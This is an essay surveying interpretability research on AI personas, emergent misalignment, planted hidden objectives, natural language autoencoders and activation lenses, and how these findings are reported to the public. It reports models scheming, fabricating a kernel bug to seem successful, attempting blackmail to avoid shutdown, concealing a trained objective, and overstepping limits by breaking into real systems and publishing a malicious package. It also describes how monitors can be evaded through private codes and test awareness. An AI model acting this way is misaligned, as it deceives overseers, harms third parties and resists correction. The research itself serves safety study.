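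*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) rejects the project more fundamentally, arguing that neither behaviour nor internal probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. This is partly right, because researchers choose which goals to consider and how much adaptation to require, and two of them could reasonably disagree about whether the Sokoban network is an agent. But both would have to accept that it took the longer route in 98.8 percent of trials when Bush and colleagues changed the plan in its third layer. The tests can establish such facts about a language model even if people never agree on what counts as an agent.

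## Is a persona found inside a model an agent?

If a character such as the thrifty grandmother were an agent, finding the internal state that produces her would be a step towards finding an agent inside the model. Since 2025, researchers have found many states that produce characters or their traits, and altering those states can greatly change a model's behaviour.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

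Betley and colleagues discovered that narrow training can make a model broadly malicious. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small dataset) on computer code with security holes, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

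To find out what had changed inside the models, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries on a middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

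The strongest of these is a feature they call the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. When the researchers added it to the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comic villain, wishing for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also responds to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It separated jailbreaks that assign the model a rule-breaking character from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The second result suggests that the feature responds to the character and not only to harmful content.

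Training a model on bad car advice strengthens the villain persona because that persona's feature helps the model predict bad advice. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the feature, its predictions of the training examples improved on every dataset of incorrect advice and became worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening the feature also affects the model's answers about everything else.

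This is good evidence of control, because the interventions worked in both directions and across several models. But the misalignment seems to involve several features rather than a single villainous persona. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona produced more recommendations to break the law but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model behaved quite like a model steered with a single feature. The change was also easy to reverse. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time.

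In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before anyone has trained a misaligned model. This controls for the possibility that directions taken from an already misaligned model only describe what the training did to it.

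### Persona vectors

Researchers who already have a trait in mind can compute a persona vector without a sparse autoencoder, by subtracting averages as in the politeness example. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that adding these vectors causes the corresponding behaviour, and that both prompts and training can strengthen or weaken them.

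Steering with such vectors can work smoothly. In *PERSONA* (2026), three language models scored replies for inventiveness from 0 to 100. Subtracting the inventiveness vector produced scores of around 40 to 43, while adding it at twice the strength produced scores of around 95 to 97.

The vectors are less reliable as measurements of some traits. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used instructions to ask a model for different levels of a trait. The requested level explained 73 to 90 percent of the variation in the vector's reading for empathy, toxicity and a few other traits, but only 34 percent for making things up.

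A high score for a trait can also hide damage to the model. In one example from *Steering at the Source* (2026), a model had to write a welcome message for nurses starting night shifts. Steering it with a "passionate" vector produced a message that scored 92.87 for passion but only 31.41 for coherence. Intervening on a few attention heads instead produced scores of 95.49 for passion and 92.77 for coherence.

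Models have such vectors long before anyone trains them to be assistants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined successive versions of OLMo-3 7B from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The vectors emerged early and remained stable.

Finding a vector for a trait does not make the trait an agent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the method to 53 traits, including "loquacious" and "somber". A vector for loquacity makes a model talk more, and nobody would conclude from this that the network contains a talkative agent. Researchers compute an "evil" vector in the same way, though it sounds more like an agent because we associate evil with plans. Before calling it one, they would need separate evidence that the steered model plans.

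### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, and asked each role the same 240 questions under five different instructions. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies that played it well enough, then found the direction along which these averages varied most. In all three models, this direction had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as evaluators and consultants at the other. The models' default character, the Assistant, was close to the consultants' end.

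Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as

*v* = mean(*h* for the Assistant) − mean(*h* for the role-played characters)

Steering models away from the Assistant persona made them more likely to fully adopt another role. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it replied that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma produce mystical, poetic prose.

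The axis also exists in base models. Steering them towards the Assistant made them complete the phrase "My job is to" more often with descriptions of supportive professions such as therapy and consulting. This suggests that the Assistant derives partly from helpful human characters that the models had already learned from ordinary text.

The researchers used the axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum *τ* for how far an activation extends along *v*:

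*h̃* = *h* − *v* · min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

In a made-up example where *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5, capping adds 3 to an activation that extends only 2 along the axis and leaves one that extends 7 unchanged. Without capping, jailbreaks that assigned the models a harmful character succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same measures, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

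A model's distance from the Assistant doesn't determine which character replaces it. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon gives more harmful replies. A model's position correlated moderately with its later harmful replies (0.39 to 0.52).

Models can also move away from the Assistant without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they drifted most when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 percent of that in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on the latest message. This is some evidence against a persistent alternative character that gradually takes control. However, such a character could be represented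 elsewhere in the activations, and the user's messages depend on the earlier conversation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that assistant training gives Claude's J-space the Assistant's "point of view". Words for empathy or safety concerns appear there while Claude is still reading a user's message, which is less typical of the base model. When Claude plays another character, the J-space may contain the word "fictional". When researchers start Claude's reply with words that go against its preferences, "BUT" appears in the J-space.

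This could mean that the Assistant remains present behind other characters, or that the model has learned to classify the text as fiction, as any competent reader would. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it. Removing the resulting J-space contents, such as "honest" and "integrity", largely undid the improvement. So, at least in this case, representations of what the Assistant might say can affect what the model does.

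### The Neuron Persona Library

The Neuron Persona Library is an online collection of replies from a much simpler experiment. The experiment used a model with 442,368 MLP neurons, which matches the count for Qwen3-8B (36 layers with 12,288 neurons each). It pushed one neuron at a time, first up and then down, and recorded the model's reply to "Who are you?" each time. About 3.9 percent of the replies (34,220 of 884,736) identified the speaker as someone or something other than an AI.

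Each neuron accounted for two replies, so at least 17,110 different neurons must have produced a persona. If each of them counted as an agent, this one model would contain at least that many agents, and possibly more, since a neuron that produced one character when pushed up and another when pushed down might count as two. But a neuron's state is a single number, which can't hold a name, a life story and a way of speaking. Those must come from the rest of the network, and changing the neuron only changes which persona appears.

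The experimenters change the neuron's activation by the same amount whether the answer will help the user, mislead them or make no difference, so the neuron doesn't choose the reply for its effects either. The experiment doesn't test whether the resulting character would pursue any goal.

The experiment does show that changing one neuron can be enough to select a character. The network already contains what it needs to write as many different people and things, and the change sometimes makes it stop identifying as an AI. This fits Lu and colleagues' conclusion that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. But about 96 percent of the replies contained no new persona, and the intervention may push a neuron to a value it would never reach on ordinary text. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic, slightly more than the number with personas, so some of the new identities may be a side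 effect of disturbing the model.

A single reply also can't show that the character is stable. Researchers could continue each conversation and ask about the character's age, work and opinions, then repeat the questions in a new conversation with the same neuron pushed. Consistent answers would mean that the neuron selects a particular persona, while a different character each time might mean that it only weakens the Assistant and that the replacement is random. Pushing random combinations of neurons with the same total strength would show how often any disturbance has this effect.

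### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose an explanation for most of these findings. In their persona selection model, a network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, because predicting a story or a speech requires some model of the people in it. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI product behaves.

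Marks and colleagues use their model to predict the effects of training by asking, for any example, what sort of character would give that reply. Someone who puts security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code should make the Assistant more like that person. If the user has explicitly asked for insecure code, the same reply only suggests a person who follows instructions. When researchers train language models on the same code but add this request, the language models don't become broadly misaligned. This is strong support for their model, because the code is the same in both cases and only what it implies about the writer differs.

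A model's stated goals can also come from fictional characters. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its "secret goal", and the model then wrote that the goal was making paperclips. That goal is well known from stories about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged it. So a model that writes that it has a secret goal may only be completing a familiar story.

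Marks and colleagues acknowledge that others had similar ideas before them. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds recommended describing a chatbot as playing a part, so that we can say the character believes or wants something without saying the same of the network. They also pointed out that the model need not have settled on one character. In twenty questions, a person chooses an object at the start, but a model can answer every question consistently without having chosen one. If the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits. A character's goal could be just as unsettled until the text requires one.

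### Character, network or neither?

An AI system can pursue goals. Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit and colluded with other sellers to fix prices. They are unsure whether such behaviour always comes from the Assistant persona.

The character may be the agent. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view, in which the network runs the simulation but has no aims of its own. They argue mainly that pretraining already teaches a network to model people who pursue goals. Assistant training consists mostly of conversations that a helpful person could have, so adapting an existing character should be easier than learning a new kind of agency.

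Another possibility is that the network is an agent that plays characters for its own purposes. People often call this the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster pictured wearing the Assistant as a mask. Networks can learn to pursue goals without imitating human characters, as game-playing networks have done through reinforcement learning alone. Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training would give language models more opportunity to do this. But they see little sign of such goals when models continue ordinary text. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. We might expect a network with its own aims to pursue them there too, though it could also have aims that this text gave it no reason to reveal.

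Marks and colleagues also describe a router, a simple mechanism that chooses between characters. For example, a model could learn to keep switching characters until the user became interested, even if none of the characters wanted to hold anyone's attention. The router might react to boredom without predicting what each character would achieve, which would make it more like the thermostat than the route planner.

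Perhaps neither the character nor the network is an agent in the sense used here. The network might produce a villain's threats or a helper's advice from learned associations, without comparing the effects of different replies. The persona experiments don't rule this out, because they changed which character was speaking but did not test whether that character would act differently if its actions had different effects.

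### Measurements that could separate these views

A coin-flip experiment shows why the question is difficult. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless probability problem if a coin landed on heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed on tails. The model continued the user's message, rather than replying as the Assistant, and wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, the trained model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model usually gave each outcome about a 50 percent chance.

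Marks and colleagues consider three explanations compatible with the result. The network itself might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view would suggest. The Assistant's traits might have leaked into the user's part of the text. Or the model might have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

It would help if the message said that the user has already cancelled both tasks and is flipping the coin only out of curiosity, so that the coin no longer decides anything. An agent that chose "heads" for its effect should then lose its preference, whereas a learned association between pleasant tasks and winning outcomes might remain. If the preference did disappear, researchers could repeat the original test while removing the Assistant Axis from the activations. If the preference survived the removal, it would be less likely to have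 leaked from the Assistant, provided that the removal had suppressed the Assistant character.

Researchers could also compare several characters by giving the grandmother, the grandson and the Assistant the same hotels to choose from, under conditions where the usual way of saving money no longer worked. If the characters hold the goals, each should adapt in a way that serves its own goal. If the network has a separate preference for one hotel company, that preference should affect all three characters, including any with a reason to avoid the company. Generating each reply many times would show whether a character has a settled goal or acquires a new one each time.

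Marks and colleagues also give an example of how a router could deceive people without a dishonest character. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob for that question. Its answer would be the same either way, but researchers could look for differences in its activations. If Alice is lying, her persona features should still be active, along with a representation of the true result that affects how she avoids revealing it. If the model has switched to Bob, the persona features should change, and restoring Alice's should make the model give the true result.

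*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores whether emergent misalignment occurs because harmful training damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, rather than because the model selects a worse character. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful examples while adding a second objective that preserves how the base model answers questionnaires as different personas. If the Assistant still became more like a villain while the other characters stayed distinct, a change of character could explain the misalignment without that damage.

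## Can interpretability reveal a goal that a model does not state?

A model could behave like a helpful Assistant and still have a goal that it never mentions. Researchers have tested whether their methods can reveal such a goal by planting goals in models and then looking for them. They call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a model organism.

### The auditing game

In 2025, Marks and other researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and tested whether teams of auditors could discover it. Auditors with black-box access could talk to the model, and those with white-box access could also examine its internals.

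The model's objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. In the first stage, it read invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

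An auditor could find a topic, a habit and a goal in this model. The topic is the biases of reward models, which the model represents. One habit is adding chocolate to recipes. A goal would mean that the model adds chocolate because it expects a higher score, and would stop if it learned that reward models had started to penalize chocolate.

Bricken and colleagues later used AI agents as the auditors. Their agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful autoencoder was mostly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would be less useful for a model whose goal did not come from any particular documents.

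### Comparing a model with its original

If auditors have a copy of the model from before its fine-tuning, they can compare the two. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculates

*δ*ⱼ = mean(*h*ⱼ in the fine-tuned model − *h*ⱼ in the original)

for each of the first five token positions *j*, using the middle layer. The text has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. The researchers then turn the difference into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, or they steer the fine-tuned model with it.

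One of the models acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its difference produced tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers used the difference to steer the model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about cat coffee.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent based on GPT-5 used the results to guess what each model had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

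These differences mostly reveal a topic. They are averages over unrelated text, so they show what the fine-tuned model leans towards everywhere rather than what it is trying to achieve in a given situation. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the agent correctly concluded that the training concerned technical cooking, but its description scored only 3 out of 5.

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, caused by training examples that all share a subject. When they removed the difference from the activations, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces, though it sometimes also made the model learn the intended lesson less well. A goal that emerged from broad training might therefore leave no such traces, and the researchers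 warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases.

### How natural language autoencoders work

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short passages of English. It has two modules, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token's vector and writes an explanation. The reconstructor reads only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

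*L* = mean of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the activation, *z* is the explanation, and AR(*z*) is the activation that the reconstructor produces from it.

The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because a language model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations as an input token. For the initial training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions.

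They then trained both modules together. The verbalizer writes explanations, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write the kind that lead to accurate reconstructions. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to predict the original activations from those explanations. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (mean of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The first stage of training reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the second reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in this objective rewards the verbalizer for telling the truth. It rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation.

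Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on the model from the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. To win, the auditor had to establish that the model had learned that its odd behaviours exploited documented biases in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time, while auditors without one won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanations of the reply described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models.

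This is a clear improvement, although the auditors still failed in at least 85 percent of runs. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the Oxford study too. Its explanations could come partly from that knowledge rather than from the activation. Researchers could check this by running the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the verbalizer still mentioned biased reward models, its explanations would be weaker evidence about the model under study.

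The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about specific biases but not about reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

NLAs mainly helped the auditors connect a behaviour they had already seen with the topic of reward-model bias, and did not help them find many more odd behaviours. This connection is useful for an investigator, but it doesn't test whether the model would stop the behaviour if reward models rewarded something else.

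Another experiment came closer to testing for a goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the NLA's explanations at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference between the results. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector.

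The edit changed the consequence of an even answer, and Claude's choice changed accordingly. This is some evidence that Claude chose even numbers for their expected effect. But the prompt supplied the reward, so the experiment did not uncover a lasting goal of Claude's own. The behaviour was also fragile, as small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and it did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

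### Can NLA explanations be false?

NLA explanations often contain invented details. When Claude read the first line of the couplet about the carrot, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several token positions were more likely to be true, so they read the explanations for recurring themes. However, these results concern claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it, unlike a claim such as "the model is planning to mislead the user".

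An explanation can also help the reconstructor by identifying the activation without describing it, as a number plate identifies a car. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method by Chalnev, in which explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

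The two modules could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information was not hidden in the exact wording. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a different kind of code in an artificial setting where the truth was known. There, pairs of modules consistently learned to use false statements that the reconstruction depended on. Paraphrasing or translating the explanations would not expose such a code, because both preserve the meaning of the false statements.

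There is also good evidence that NLAs can find information a model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the period of a book or the age of a blogger. It usually did better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text itself. Two other papers tested models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the word appeared in explanations at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied NLAs to the difference between such a model and its original, and recovered the word for most of the models.

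But more training does not always make NLAs better at this. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind answers to math problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may learn to replace facts that interest an auditor with facts that are more useful to the reconstructor.

### Words such as "reward" and "secretly"

The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. It does not use a second language model, which could make things up. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the lens to the model from the auditing game. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words, even when the user had only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the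 older logit lens showed neither word in the model with the objective.

The researchers also examined a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained on documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks. Reinforcement learning on such tasks then taught it to cheat and made it more broadly misaligned. The researchers gave this model a user's request for a function to check credit-card numbers and started its reply with "I". At that point, the lens gave "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a comparison model, it gave ordinary words such as "code" and "request".

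The lens was therefore a good screening tool for these two models, but it is less clear that it detected their intentions. In the second model, the deceptive words were already common after it was trained on the documents, before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning made the words more frequent, and safety training then made them less frequent. At least part of the signal must come from the subject of the documents, as with the traces of narrow fine-tuning. But the words appeared only in response to coding requests, which is where the model misbehaved.

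To test whether the words "secretly" and "trick" reflect an intention to deceive or only the topic, researchers could train another model on documents that describe the same tricks but condemn them. If that model did not cheat and the lens still gave those words, they would be a sign of the topic.

The researchers also used the lens on models without a planted flaw. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. "Panic" is weak evidence of an emotional reaction, since programmers also use the word for a kernel crash, but "fake" is better evidence that the model represented the bug as fabricated. The model's apparent goal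 of seeming successful still has to be inferred from its behavior.

### What removing test awareness can show about motive

A model may behave well in a test because it knows it is in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of this by reading NLA explanations at 50 random positions in each Claude Opus 4.6 transcript. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any explanation referred to a test. By this measure, Claude was aware of the test in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although it never said so. The figure was 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations with users.

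The measure rose when the researchers steered Claude towards test awareness and fell when they steered against it. Making the prompts more realistic also tended to lower it. But the percentages do not measure how strongly Claude believed that it was in a test. Some explanations counted as showing test awareness because they mentioned a benchmark's format, and Claude could recognise a SWE-bench problem without thinking that someone was judging its answer.

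The work on the Jacobian lens goes further by removing the model's awareness that a scenario is fictional. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. As Claude read the emails, the lens produced the words "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat" and "survival". It also produced "fake" and "fictional".

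The researchers removed the J-lens vectors for 28 words and fragments related to tests and fiction, at every token position in the middle layers. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times with the removal and 30 times without it.

| | Unmodified | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude says in its reasoning that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Claude attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs (7%) |

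This shows that the vectors helped to prevent blackmail in this scenario. The unmodified model could still attempt it occasionally. Even with a true rate of 1 percent, 180 independent runs would contain no attempts about one time in six. Claude may also have had reasons to refuse besides recognising the test, since in the large majority of runs after the removal it still declined and gave ethical reasons.

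The experiment provides less evidence about motive. Claude might have had a goal of resisting the shutdown and behaved well to pass the test, in which case the removal exposed a concealed goal. But it might also have refused to blackmail because it treated the story as fiction and the threat as unreal. Removing "fake" and "fictional" would lead to more blackmail in both cases.

As in other steering experiments, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model in general. Removing the same number of unrelated vectors would help measure how much.

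Researchers could test whether Claude chose blackmail to prevent the shutdown by repeating the removal in a story where blackmail couldn't prevent it. For example, the executive might already have handed the decision to someone who doesn't care about the affair. If Claude stopped attempting blackmail, that would be evidence that it had a goal of avoiding shutdown. If the attempts continued at the same rate, it might only be continuing a familiar plot.

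### Evidence from Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

In 2026, Anthropic had to investigate the motives of several Claude models that had broken into real systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which ask a model to break into a machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

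Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) relied on the transcripts. It concluded that the models had believed they were in a simulation and found no evidence that any of them had pursued a goal of its own. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its claim about the models' beliefs because it had relied too heavily on what they said they believed. The new investigation also used experiments and interpretability tools. The table gives some of its results for Mythos 5. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word.

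| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the model's reasoning | The model clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet in 1% of its actions. Separate copies that saw each piece of evidence alone judged 79% of it to be from real systems. |
| Asking follow-up questions | The model admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when told that its answer was private. |
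| Editing the transcript | At one point, stronger evidence of a real system raised how often the model said its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Its actions did not change significantly. |
| Natural language autoencoder | Explanations suggested "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called the environment simulated. |
| Template lens | Words such as "probably" were elevated at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. |

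Anthropic mainly concludes that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a biased way and was reckless. The first three methods support these conclusions without reading activations. Anthropic considers the interpretability results inconclusive on their own, though they weakly suggest that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

Even that may overstate what the 19 percent means. In one case, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, but the NLA's explanation was that a real Stripe page had loaded. The verbalizer may have detected features of a genuine Stripe page while the model still represented its situation as a simulation. Running the same analysis on a convincing simulation would show how often the explanations describe simulated content as real.

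NLA explanations also showed signs of rationalization for 103 of 2,430 answers (4 percent) in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its environment was simulated. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the explanation may only summarize the text.

The investigators had a better comparison for another model, an internal research model that had attacked other companies' systems. They found signs of rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack real targets but continued anyway. They found no reliable signs in answers where it chose to stop. But the signs were rare. At the same rate, a group of 30 answers would contain none almost a quarter of the time by chance.

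The edited transcripts are better evidence about motive, because they show what the model did when its situation was changed. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of trials when it had just read a reminder to stay within its assigned task. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 percent. When it read an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live host on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route. When the research model was allowed to abandon its task without penalty soon after its target had gone offline, it always did so.

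This looks more like a learned habit of continuing with an assigned task than an independent goal of attacking companies. The models searched flexibly for ways to complete the exercise, so they may well have been pursuing a goal, but one that came from the prompt. Anthropic again found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

### Planted goals come with an answer

In the auditing game, researchers know whether an auditor is right because they planted the objective. They have no such way to check a goal that emerged during ordinary training. If an auditor reported that a commercial model had a hidden goal of getting high scores from reward models, no training record would confirm or refute the report.

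Tests on model organisms must measure false alarms as well as successes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 model in 100 has a hidden goal, and that an auditor correctly identifies the goal in 15 percent of those models but reports a goal that doesn't exist in 2 percent of the others. Among 10,000 models, the auditor would make 15 correct reports and 198 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its reports would be right.

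Investigators can sometimes confirm an NLA explanation independently. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker, often well before any plausible clue appeared in the text. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data, and they found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. The NLA had helped to explain a natural behaviour, and the training data confirmed the explanation. But this behaviour was a habit with a simple cause. A goal might be harder to confirm this way, because it could come from thousands of varied tasks, none of which would look suspicious alone.

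When a model's actual goal is unknown, the best test of a supposed goal is whether it predicts what the model will do when circumstances change. Current methods predict this poorly. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In their own tests, they used explanations to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and their changes to the method did not help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in different circumstances. If so, an auditor who suspects a hidden goal will have to change the circumstances and run the model again.

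## How are these findings reported to the public?

Most people who have heard that a language model plans ahead or hides a goal read it in a company's summary or a news article rather than in the papers. A claim can become stronger each time someone retells it. Two findings from 2026 attracted enough coverage to show where this happens: the J-space in Claude, and a claim that single neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought.

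### From the J-space paper to a "hidden inner monologue"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues, takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic used more everyday language in its July 2026 summary for general readers. It described Claude as having a word "on its mind" when the corresponding J-space pattern is active, and wrote that the lens can catch Claude "privately noticing" that it is in a test. The Decoder went further with the title *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*.

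A monologue is connected speech by one speaker, but the Jacobian lens lists single tokens without relating them to each other. The lens would also make almost any representation look like words, because it has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Anthropic's finding that Claude's workspace is "built almost entirely out of words" is therefore at least partly a result of the method. Anthropic suggests a different reason, that producing words is the only kind of action Claude can take. The Decoder repeats the observation as a difference between Claude and people, who also think in images and sounds.

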